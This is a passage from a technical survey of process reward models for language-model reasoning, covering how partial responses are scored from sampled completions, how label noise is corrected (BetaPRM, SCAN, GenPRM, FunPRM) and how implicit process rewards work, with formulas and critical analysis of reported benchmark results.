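This is called bootstrapping in reinforcement learning, because the network's current estimates serve as its training targets. Suppose the base model continues a prefix with one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the network currently scores the two extensions 0.8 and 0.2. The target for the prefix is the weighted average, 0.74. This is steadier than a sampled outcome, which would sometimes be 1 and sometimes 0, but any error in the scores of longer prefixes carries over to the shorter ones. Bootstrapping can also train the network on responses that the base model didn't write, since the target weights each extension's score by the base model's probability. FaRMA's best-token loss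 has the same form, but with a maximum instead of the average.

Mudgal and colleagues tested both versions with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the base model and the scorer. In one experiment the reward was the logarithm of the response length, which a program can measure exactly. Using CD-Q to choose the best of six candidate blocks at a time produced responses about as long as those from Best-of-50, and departed about as far from the base model. CD-FUDGE did much worse in the same block-by-block search. Its predictions of length were also much noisier, which Mudgal and colleagues suspect was the cause.

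The difference disappeared on HH-RLHF dialogue. Both versions clearly improved on the base model when choosing among blocks, but neither matched Best-of-N. On finished responses, CD-FUDGE agreed with human preferences in 62.9% of test pairs and CD-Q in 63.1%, while the reward model that supplied their training signal agreed in 70.9%. Both versions therefore lost a good deal of information even about finished responses, where they had no future text to predict, and bootstrapping didn't help.

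The CD-Q scorers guided other PaLM 2 models without retraining, and did about as well as Best-of-N. In principle, the value of a partial response depends on which model completes it, but related models seem similar enough for the scores to remain useful.

### Hard and soft labels in Math-Shepherd

Math-Shepherd brought sampled completions to step-by-step mathematics in 2023. Wang and colleagues sample $N$ completions after each step and compare the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. They define two labels:

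$$\text{hard} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \text{soft} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}.$$

The soft label is the fraction of completions that succeed, so it estimates the value. The hard label is 1 if any of the completing model's $N$ completions reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so it depends on $N$. A prefix with a 5% chance of success gets a hard label of 1 in 19% of cases with four completions and in 34% with eight.

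The team sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and removed duplicates. LLemma-7B, a mathematical language model, then generated eight completions from every step. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The team trained the PRM on hard labels because these fit ordinary language modelling, with the network predicting one of two special tokens after each step.

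The researchers checked the labels against 160 GSM8K steps that they annotated by hand. Hard labels from four completions by LLaMA2-70B matched the human labels 86% of the time. With more completions, the hard labels matched less often, because a wrong step had more chances to lead to a right answer, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones. Even so, verifiers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

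In the main experiment, each method chose among 256 finished solutions. Majority voting takes the most common final answer, and the weighted vote adds up the PRM scores of all solutions that share an answer. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model writing the solutions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | Vote weighted by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
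| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

On the easier GSM8K, the PRM led the ORM by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. The PRM also had the advantage of more computation, since a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 additional completions that the ORM did not use. Choosing among finished solutions also does not test whether the step scores can guide a search.

On MATH, the PRM also outperformed one trained on PRM800K's human labels, although it did worse than that model on ProcessBench. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large and that its solutions resembled the ones under test, while those in PRM800K were written by GPT-4. Another likely reason is that the two tests measure different abilities. Hard labels teach a network which prefixes can still lead to a right answer, which helps more with choosing a solution, as on MATH, than with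 locating its first mistake, as on ProcessBench.

### Finding the first error with fewer completions

Labelling every step separately takes a lot of computation, much of it redundant. If completions still succeed after step 8, steps 1 to 8 are probably fine and need no separate tests. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find the first error by binary search. Its method, OmegaPRM, tests a prefix with eight completions. If any succeeds, the search moves to the later part of the solution, and if all fail, it moves to the earlier part.

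Take a 16-step solution with a wrong answer, whose first error is in step 11:

| Prefix tested | Result of eight completions | Steps that may hold the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–8 | some succeed | 9–16 |
| Steps 1–12 | all fail | 9–12 |
| Steps 1–10 | some succeed | 11–12 |
| Steps 1–11 | all fail | 11 |

The binary search tests 4 prefixes with 8 completions each, for a total of 32 completions, while testing all 15 unfinished prefixes would use 120. Most of the tested prefixes are also long, so their completions are short. If every completed solution had 16 steps, the binary search would generate 184 steps, compared with 960 for testing every prefix. For a solution with $M$ steps, the number of completions grows with $\log M$ instead of $M$.

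However, the search measures success fractions for only four prefixes and provides no labels after the first error. Luo and colleagues follow Lightman and colleagues in considering labels up to that point sufficient. A completion that recovers from an error can also send the search into the wrong half.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reduces the number of tests further. In the 22,000 wrong solutions it analyzed, the position of the first error correlated strongly with the problem's difficulty. The search therefore starts where an error is likely for a problem of that difficulty, instead of in the middle. In the paper's worked example, this takes two tests instead of three.

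OmegaPRM also keeps its completions in a tree. A completion that ended in a wrong answer can become the next solution to search, starting from a prefix whose success fraction $c$ is already known. The algorithm prefers completions for which

$$0.5^{\,1-c} \times 0.9^{\,\ell/500}$$

is high, where $\ell$ is the length in tokens, and adds a bonus for prefixes it has rarely visited. A wrong 250-token completion scores 0.89 if 90% of completions from the same prefix succeeded, and 0.51 if only 10% did. The search thus concentrates on mistakes the model usually avoids, which are probably harder for a PRM to notice than obvious ones.

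Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 15 million data points with the same computation that produced 200,000 by labelling every step, a 75-fold gain. That gain is hard to reconcile with the number of completions the algorithm needs. At eight completions per label, 200,000 labels take 1.6 million completions, so OmegaPRM would have to get more than nine labels from each completion, whereas the search above uses 32 completions to establish the status of 11 steps. The two counts may use different units, and the fourfold saving in the example is a safer guide to what binary search contributes.

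The team trained its PRM on 1.5 million of these labels and used it to weight a vote among 64 solutions. The paper's headline result is that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of this gain came from voting, which reached 67.2% without a PRM. Weighting the same vote with a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and using one trained on Math-Shepherd's data gave 67.2%. For Gemma 2 27B, voting alone reached 54.7% and OmegaPRM reached 58.2%. OmegaPRM was the best option for both models, but it added only 2.2 points over voting alone for Gemini Pro and 3.5 for Gemma 2 27B.

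Luo and colleagues also compared kinds of label on a small test of step correctness. A PRM trained on soft labels was right 70.1% of the time, against 63.3% with hard labels and 64.2% with pairwise comparisons of steps. Wang and colleagues had found no such difference, but they tested how well PRMs chose among finished solutions, where errors on individual steps may matter less. *ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies OmegaPRM to questions that require document retrieval. It uses a rule between soft and hard labels, marking a step correct if more than half of its completions succeed.

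### Retraining the scorer along with the generator

A PRM can become less useful when the model it guides improves. Before reinforcement learning, Mistral-7B solved 37.3% of MATH-500 when Math-Shepherd's PRM chose among 256 solutions, compared with 35.1% with majority voting. After reinforcement learning, it solved 41.1% with the same PRM and 42.3% with voting. Wang and colleagues concluded that the original PRM was no longer good enough for the stronger model.

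Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, therefore train the two models in turns:

1. The generator and the current scorer build a search tree for each training problem.
2. A program or a language model checks the final answers in the tree against the known ones.
3. The generator trains on the solutions with right answers.
4. The scorer trains on step values calculated from the checked tree.
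5. The next round starts with both new models.

The step values combine correctness with progress. Let $m_k$ be the smallest number of further steps that leads to a right answer in the tree. Let $s_k$ be $+1$ if the tree contains a right answer beyond step $k$ or at it, and $-1$ if it doesn't. Starting from $v_0 = 0$, the value after step $k$ is

$$v_k = \max\left(0,\; v_{k-1} + s_k\, \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1}\right).$$

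If the tree has no shorter route to the answer, the steps of a correct four-step solution get the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If a wrong step follows step 2, its $m_k$ stays at 2 and the value falls from 0.5 to 0.33. On a correct path, the value depends only on how much of the path is complete. The first step gets 0.25 even if the generator would always succeed from there, so the value is not an expected reward. It suits a tree search that compares prefixes of different lengths, because a nearly finished solution ranks above a short prefix.

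The first scorer needs training data before any search can start. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues calculated values from trees built without a scorer. For science, they took 11,554 questions with worked solutions and had a weak model add alternative steps, which they assumed were all wrong.

Two rounds of training gave mixed results for the generators. The averages in the table cover MATH and two other sets of difficult questions.

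| Model | MATH: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Average: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 31.4% | 34.3% | 24.8% | 27.6% | 29.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% | 22.3% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.9% | 33.6% | 33.8% | 35.9% |

The averages rose each time, but two of the three models ended up worse on MATH, even though most of the training problems were mathematical. Llama's final average was also no higher than the untrained model's with a few solved examples in its prompt.

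The evidence for the scorer is somewhat better. With solutions from Mistral-7B, a vote weighted by its scores reached 39.0% on MATH-500, compared with 38.3% for a vote weighted by Math-Shepherd's PRM. After the first round of training, the guided search didn't beat majority voting on MATH at every budget. After further training, it reached 48.5%, while voting reached 42.5%. This result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better scores, because Zhang and colleagues had retrained both models by then.

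### Scoring hidden states before any code exists

The procedure can also label prefixes that are not text. In latent reasoning, a language model performs some steps before it starts writing, feeding its hidden state, a vector of numbers, back in as the next input instead of producing tokens. Nobody can read such a prefix to label it, but a developer can let the model finish and test the result. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) did this to assign Math-Shepherd's hard and soft labels to the six hidden vectors that a latent-reasoning model produces for each problem.

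*Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* (Bitan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to translate programs between serial code, CUDA and OpenMP (the last two are ways to write parallel code). Choices about how to divide the work affect the whole program and are hard to fix later, so it makes sense to intervene before the model writes any code. The base model is a frozen LLaMA-3.3-70B, and the scorer is a 7-billion-parameter model with an added layer that converts the base model's hidden states into inputs the scorer can use.

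At each of six latent steps in a training example, the system tries three versions of the hidden state, one unchanged and two with random noise. The base model finishes a program from each version. A program earns 0.30 for compiling, 0.25 for running and up to 0.45 for other checks, which include test results, similarity to a reference program and another language model's assessment. The label is the average score of the three programs, and the scorer learns to predict it using squared error. At decoding time, the system tries eight versions of the hidden state at each of twelve steps and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. It then writes the code once.

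The test set has 76 translation tasks. A translation counts as a success if it compiles, runs and behaves like the reference program.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model without latent reasoning | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuned base model | 33.5% |
| Latent reasoning, unguided | 32.9% |
| Latent reasoning, random choice of version | 27.3% |
| Latent reasoning, choice by scorer | 42.1% |

The gain over unguided latent reasoning was 9.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 15.8. When every method could repair failed programs up to three times, the gain was 8.8 points. Scoring increased average generation time only slightly, from 145.7 to 147.3 seconds per task.

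The random choice did worse than no intervention, so noise usually harms the reasoning and the scorer must be avoiding much of that harm. A separate test with three versions per step supports this. The scorer picked the best version 36% of the time, compared with 32% for random choice, but its pick was at least as good as the unchanged state 79% of the time, compared with 67% for random choice. The labels may explain why the scorer is better at avoiding bad versions than at finding the best one. Each label averages over three versions of the same state, so it reflects the quality of nearby versions as a group more than that of any single version.

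The results depended heavily on the choice of reward. A scorer trained only on compiling, running and behavioral tests reached 26.8%, and one trained only on the softer signals of similarity and opinion reached 29.4%, both below unguided reasoning. Bitan and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail signals are too sparse on their own, and that similarity and opinion are too weak as evidence of whether a program works. The results are encouraging, but they come from one base model and 76 tasks, so they don't show that the method works in general.

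### What developers need to know in advance

Sampling completions avoids having to judge a partial response directly, but it still requires a way to judge the finished ones. Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM and ReST-MCTS\* need a known answer for every training problem. For code, tests can be used instead, though Bitan and colleagues also needed reference programs. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues describe automated labelling for machine translation and for mathematics with images, where the finished output can also be evaluated automatically.

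For dialogue and summaries, the judge is usually a reward model trained on human preferences. Any mistakes it makes in scoring finished responses carry over into the labels, and sampling more completions doesn't correct them. For example, if the reward model scores long answers too highly, the scorer will learn to give high scores to beginnings that lead to long answers.

Even with a reliable judge, the labels can't distinguish good prefixes from bad ones if the completing model always succeeds or always fails. If it succeeds 1% of the time from a sound prefix, eight completions will all fail 92% of the time, and the prefix will get the same label as one with a fatal error. For this reason, Luo and colleagues filter out problems that are too easy or too hard. Sun and colleagues give the hard ones to a stronger model and discard those it can't solve either. This makes more problems usable,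 but the labels then measure how often the stronger model succeeds, not the base model that the scorer will guide.

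## Errors in sampled labels and how they are corrected

A label based on sampled completions can be wrong for three reasons. The completions may succeed or fail by chance, they may come from a model other than the one the scorer will guide, and they may reach the right answer from a prefix that contains a mistake. Sampling more completions reduces only the first source of error.

### Chance, the completing model and flawed reasoning

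If a prefix has a true success probability $q$, the success fraction from $N$ completions has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$. At $q = 0.5$, eight completions give a standard error of 0.18, and halving it takes 32 completions. Hard labels mark a prefix "correct" if at least one completion succeeds. With eight completions, a prefix with a 10% success rate gets the label "correct" with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so two attempts to label it would disagree about half the time.

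When a network averages out the noise over many similar prefixes, it learns to predict the success rate $q$ from soft labels. From hard labels based on eight completions, it learns to predict $1-(1-q)^8$, which is 0.57 for $q = 0.1$ and 0.996 for $q = 0.5$. Hard labels therefore give the network almost no way to learn that a prefix with a 90% success rate is better than one with 50%.

Unlimited completions would not remove the second error, because they would give the exact value for the model that generated them, not for the base model.

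The third error, a high score for a repairable mistake, matters only to developers who want to know whether the reasoning is correct. It isn't an error if the search only has to find right answers.

For the prefix with a 10% success rate, which labels are mistaken depends on why the model usually fails. If the prefix's reasoning is sound and the problem is hard, "correct" is the right label, and the 43% of labeling attempts that produce "incorrect" are mistaken. If the prefix contains an error that the model fixes one time in ten, the 57% that produce "correct" are mistaken.

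### Sampled labels against a model judge and human labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with sampled completions and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model, judge every step. The third set of labels, from PRM800K, was made by humans. They trained all the PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematical model. Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks.

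| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampled completions, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite order on the two tests. The differences are small on Best-of-8, where majority voting beat all four PRMs with 66.2%, but large on ProcessBench. More data didn't close the gap there, since a PRM trained on several solutions to each of about 500,000 problems reached only 40.2.

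The comparison between sampling and the judge is the cleanest because only the labels differ. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on sampled labels found the first error in 12.1% of flawed solutions and accepted 54.4% of correct ones, compared with 22.3% and 95.4% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. One would expect sampled labels to lead the PRM to reject many correct solutions if completions often fail from sound prefixes of hard problems.

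Zhang and colleagues attribute the opposite rankings to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps. Best-of-8 gives full credit for choosing such a solution, so a PRM that detects the flaw and rejects the solution can score lower. ProcessBench contains 521 of these solutions. Averaged over the benchmark's four sources, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data identified the error in 3.8% of such solutions, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

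Some PRMs also seem to rely heavily on the final answer. Four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of responses. For PRMs trained on sampled labels, using only the last step's score in Best-of-8 worked better than using the product or minimum of the step scores, while the reverse held for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. This is expected because sampled labels teach a PRM to estimate values.

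### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues combine the two automatic methods in what they call consensus filtering:

1. Find the first step from which all eight completions fail.
2. Ask the judge for the first wrong step.
3. Keep the solution if both methods name the same step, or if neither finds an error. Otherwise discard it.

Only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter mainly helps when flawed reasoning reaches a right answer, because the judge examines the step itself. It also removes many labels that were wrong by chance. Labels that both methods get wrong stay in the data, and the filter probably removes many of the hardest solutions, because the two methods are most likely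 to disagree on them.

Filtering also changed which labels worked best. Hard and soft labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered solutions, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. A soft label of 0.4 for a sound step on a hard problem is a reasonable estimate of the step's value but a misleading measure of its correctness. For the same reason, raising the number of successes required for a "correct" label made the PRMs steadily worse. The best threshold was one success in eight, despite the noise calculated above.

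The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered hard labels, reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench. In Best-of-8 it scored 67.6% and beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks. The judge that filtered its data scores only 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to find errors directly, so the PRM did more than copy the judge, and the completions must have contributed something the judge lacked.

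### BetaPRM: a score and its reliability

In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li and colleagues address the first error, chance. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts both the success probability of a prefix and how reliable that prediction is. It treats the unknown success probability $q$ as a draw from a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. The network sets the distribution's mean $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the distribution narrower.

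Given $q$, the number of successes $K$ among $N$ completions follows the binomial distribution. Averaging over all possible values of $q$ gives the Beta-Binomial probability

$$P(K \mid N, a, b) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+a,\; N-K+b)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $a = \mu\kappa$, $b = (1-\mu)\kappa$ and $B$ is the Beta function. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Suppose the network predicts $\mu = 0.5$ and there are 16 completions. With a very large $\kappa$, the predicted probability is 0.196 for eight successes and 0.002 for two. With $\kappa = 2$, each of the 17 possible counts has a probability of 0.059. The very large $\kappa$ therefore gives a lower loss when the count is close to the expected eight (1.6 instead of 2.8), but a much higher loss when the count is far from it (6.3 instead of 2.8).

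Cross-entropy with the soft label $K/N$ already allows for random error in the count, because it equals the binomial negative log-likelihood divided by $N$, apart from a constant. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between ordinary training and BetaPRM when they object that ordinary training treats $K/N$ as if it were the true probability. BetaPRM adds a second parameter, $\kappa$, which can reflect how much the true success probabilities vary among prefixes that the network represents similarly.

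The mean, $\mu$, is the probability of the token "Yes" as opposed to "No" at the end of a step, as in many PRMs, while the concentration, $\kappa$, comes from a small added layer. An extra loss term, $|\mu - K/N|\,\kappa$, penalizes high confidence where the prediction and the count disagree, and adjusts only $\kappa$. Removing this term lowered Best-of-16 accuracy by 1.02 points on average.

A search can convert the two outputs into a standard deviation,

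$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For a step with a score of 0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.20 if $\kappa = 3$ and 0.05 if $\kappa = 63$.

The experiments used mathematical problems with images and 16 completions for every training prefix. In Best-of-16, BetaPRM ranked solutions by their average step score, minus a penalty for the share of steps with a high $\sigma$. It beat an ordinary PRM by an average of 1.29 to 3.37 points over four benchmarks, depending on which of four language models the PRMs started from. It detected wrong steps about as well as the ordinary PRM, with overall F1 between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher. The gain in Best-of-16 therefore probably comes more from the reliability estimate than from better scores.

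### Spending completions where the scores are uncertain

BetaPRM's reliability estimate also lets a search decide how much to generate. Li and colleagues call their procedure adaptive computation allocation:

1. Generate a small batch of solutions, and score each by the average of $\mu - \lambda\sigma$ over its steps, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for uncertainty.
2. Put a band around each score, wider for solutions with more uncertain steps.
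3. Stop if the bottom of the leader's band is above the top of every other band.
4. Otherwise take the competitor whose band reaches highest. Cut it before its first step with a low cautious score, or before its most uncertain step if no score is that low.
5. Generate new continuations from the remaining prefix, and repeat from the second step until the total reaches 16.

Across two PRMs and four benchmarks, this procedure used 16.76% to 33.57% fewer tokens than Best-of-16 and was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.0 points. The largest token reduction was on MathVerse, where accuracy rose from 44.47% to 45.58%. Without early stopping, the procedure was usually less accurate than Best-of-16 and never more accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that extra candidates can make an imperfect scorer less likely to select an answer that was already good.

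They also tried the procedure with an ordinary PRM, replacing the learned uncertainty with $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is highest when the score $\mu$ is 0.5. This was less accurate in all eight comparisons and used more tokens in seven.

Neither output corrects the other two errors. If the completing model reliably repairs a certain kind of mistake, BetaPRM will learn to give that mistake a high score with high confidence.

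### FunPRM: correcting prefix rewards with unit tests

Unit tests provide cleaner labels for program code. They check what a finished program does, so a program is less likely to pass by luck than a solution with a single numerical answer. The scores of unfinished programs still come from sampled completions and are noisier. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the test results for finished programs to correct these scores.

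Treating every line of code as a step can produce hundreds of steps, so the scores first need a larger unit. The prompt asks the base model to write the main function first, followed by helper functions, each with a short description. Each function then counts as one step.

The correction works through a table with one adjustable number for each training prefix. FunPRM adds this number to the sampled reward and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training repeats three operations:

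1. Update the PRM by one small step towards the corrected prefix rewards.
2. Measure how well the updated PRM predicts the unit-test results of finished programs.
3. Change the corrections in the direction that would have made those predictions better.

For example, if a prefix has a sampled reward of 0.25 and training towards a higher reward would improve the predictions for finished programs, its correction increases. This is a form of meta-learning, because one training process adjusts the data for another. It can reduce chance errors and any bias that shows up in the predictions for finished programs. But the corrected reward may improve those predictions and still differ from the prefix's true success probability.

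On 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 77.1% with one attempt. Choosing among eight programs raised this to 79.4% with an ORM and 80.9% with FunPRM. Without the reward correction, FunPRM reached 80.2%, which is only one fewer problem solved, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that the correction helps. FunPRM also had the best overall results with four other base models on two benchmarks, but those comparisons don't test the correction separately.

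### SCAN: allowing for the completing model's ability

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the second error. It first compares sampled labels with the human labels in ProcessBench, using four completing models and eight completions per step. When the sampled labels placed the first mistake too early, the completing model was usually weak on that problem and failed even from correct prefixes. When they placed it too late, the model had repaired the mistake at first and failed only after more errors accumulated.

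Ding and colleagues predict where such errors occur by measuring how often the completing model solves the problem from the beginning. They call this fraction the model's self-confidence, $SC$, although it measures success and not the model's own opinion. Labels were much more accurate on problems with high self-confidence, and the wrong labels on these problems mostly placed the mistake a step or two late.

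SCAN uses these findings in both the choice of data and the labels:

1. The model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, which also gives its self-confidence.
2. On problems it usually solves, solutions with right answers count as correct throughout, with no further sampling.
3. For solutions with wrong answers to these problems, the model generates eight completions from every step.
4. Steps well before the first complete failure get the label 1. The failing step and the two steps before it get the label
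$$\min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC},\, 1\right),$$
where $c_t$ is the success fraction after step $t$.

Sampled labels tend to place errors too late, and the soft labels near the failure allow for this. Dividing by $SC$ makes labels from different models more comparable. If a strong model solves a problem 80% of the time and succeeds from a prefix 40% of the time, the label is 0.5. A weaker model with rates of 40% and 20% gives the same label. This assumes that a weaker model's success rate is lower by the same proportion from every prefix, which won't hold if only the stronger model can repair a particular mistake.

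SCAN used a 1.5-billion-parameter model for all the sampling and produced 101,000 training examples with 6% of the usual inference compute. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on these examples reached an average F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 of a PRM trained on the human-labelled PRM800K dataset. Adding 97,000 examples from two other models raised the F1 to 59.1, and Best-of-8 accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for the PRM trained on PRM800K and 68.7% for majority voting.

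The paper's headline gain of 39.2 points on ProcessBench is less informative because its baseline is an untrained model prompted to find errors, which scored 19.9, rather than a PRM trained on uncorrected labels. SCAN also does worse on hard problems than its average suggests. On the Olympiad problems, a PRM trained on SCAN's larger dataset had an F1 of 45.9 and accepted only 47.8% of correct solutions, while one trained on the human labels had an F1 of 50.7 and accepted 87.3%. Selecting problems that the completing model usually solves makes the labels more accurate, but gives the PRM little training on harder problems.

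### GenPRM: measuring each step against the one before

SCAN compares a prefix with the model's chances at the start of the problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, compare it with the chances one step earlier. If $\hat V_{t-1}$ and $\hat V_t$ are the success fractions before and after step $t$, the relative progress is

$$P_t = \frac{\hat V_t}{\hat V_{t-1}},$$

and the step counts as correct if $P_t$ is at least 0.8. A step that lowers the success fraction from 0.6 to 0.3 is therefore wrong, although its hard label would be "correct". A step that lowers it from 0.10 to 0.09 is still correct. The ratio partly cancels the effect of a weak completing model or a hard problem, and it can catch mistakes that the model sometimes repairs.

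A ratio of two noisy estimates is very noisy. Suppose the true success probability stays at 0.5 after a harmless step. The ratio would fall below 0.8 about 31% of the time with eight completions per estimate, and about 10% of the time with 64. Zhao and colleagues use 64 completions per step for most problems, 128 if the model solves fewer than 10% of attempts from the start, and 32 if it solves at least 90%. They then have another language model, QwQ-32B, label the steps, and discard every solution in which its label for any step differs from the relative label. This removes about 51% of the data.

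Unlike most PRMs, GenPRM scores a step by first writing an analysis of it and a short program to check it. It runs the program and then outputs "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the score. A version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 23,000 examples, reached an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, or 80.5 when it averaged eight judgments per step.

Relative progress accounts for only a small part of this result. With hard labels instead, GenPRM scored 73.2 with one judgment and 78.5 with eight. Written reasoning mattered far more, since a version trained on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" directly scored only 60.0. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 both gave 73.5. A threshold of 1.0 lowered the single-judgment score to 72.3, as one would expect if noise made many harmless steps look harmful. The reported comparison of thresholds used ProcessBench itself, so the two-point gain at 0.8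 may partly come from choosing the best setting.

### Discounting completions that repair the mistake

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) address the third error in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They argue that a step is correct or incorrect regardless of which model continues from it. They found that hard labels from seven completing models matched the human labels in PRM800K's test set for only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on the model. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

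Their first correction uses a language model to check whether each successful completion explicitly corrects the step in question. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. Suppose three of eight completions succeed, and all three begin by fixing an arithmetic mistake in the step. The hard label then changes from "correct" to "wrong", unless the model misses the fix in even one of them.

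With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%, but about a third of the labels were still wrong by the human standard. Discounting repairs can't correct the label of a sound step whose completions fail, because there is no repair to discount.

The second correction is meant for these cases. After training a PRM on the filtered labels, Xie and colleagues compare its scores with the labels. They replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold, so a step labelled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.85 would get the label 0.85. They then train the PRM again. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1 over three rounds.

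The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 128,000 solutions. For Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generated the candidate solutions, and accuracy is averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Repairs discounted | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Repairs discounted and labels revised | 57.4 | 75.9% |

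Without correction, choosing responses by PRM score was less accurate than taking the model's single most likely response, which was right 72.7% of the time. With both corrections, this method matched majority voting, at 75.8%.

Revising labels works when errors are scattered, because the PRM can learn the right pattern from similar steps with better labels. Xie and colleagues justify the revision by saying that little noise remains after the first correction, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that about a third of such labels differ from human judgments. If completions consistently fail after a certain kind of correct step, the PRM will learn to give that kind of step a low score too. Its score will then match the label, so the revision will not correct the error.

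## Learning partial scores from outcome labels without sampling completions

To save compute, some methods score partial responses without sampling completions. They need only preferences, outcome labels or known answers, and they get the scores from a language model's probabilities or its written reasoning.

### Implicit process rewards

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays frozen, while training changes the other copy, $\pi$. They define the reward of a whole response as

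$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

so a response has a positive reward if training has made it more probable. This reward works with the usual ORM losses. Using it in the Bradley-Terry loss gives DPO, the fine-tuning method. With right-or-wrong labels, $\sigma(r)$ serves as the predicted probability of a right answer, and the model learns by cross-entropy.

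Both models also assign a probability to every prefix, so the same formula gives a prefix score:

$$s(x,y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)}.$$

This score equals the soft value of $r$ when the reference model completes the prefix:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]
&= \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \\
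&= \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})
= \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line splits each response's probability into a prefix part and a completion part. The reference model's completion probabilities cancel, and the trained model's add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $s$. Computing the average over all possible completions therefore requires no sampling.

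A step's score is the prefix score after the step minus the prefix score before it. This example uses $\beta = 0.05$, as in the experiments, and sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in each step.

| Step | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, trained | Step score | Prefix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | −10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −8 | −14 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −5 | −4 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

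The step scores add up to the reward of the whole response, −0.15. Yuan and colleagues rank finished responses by their lowest step score, which is −0.30 here.

### An exact soft value of an imperfect reward

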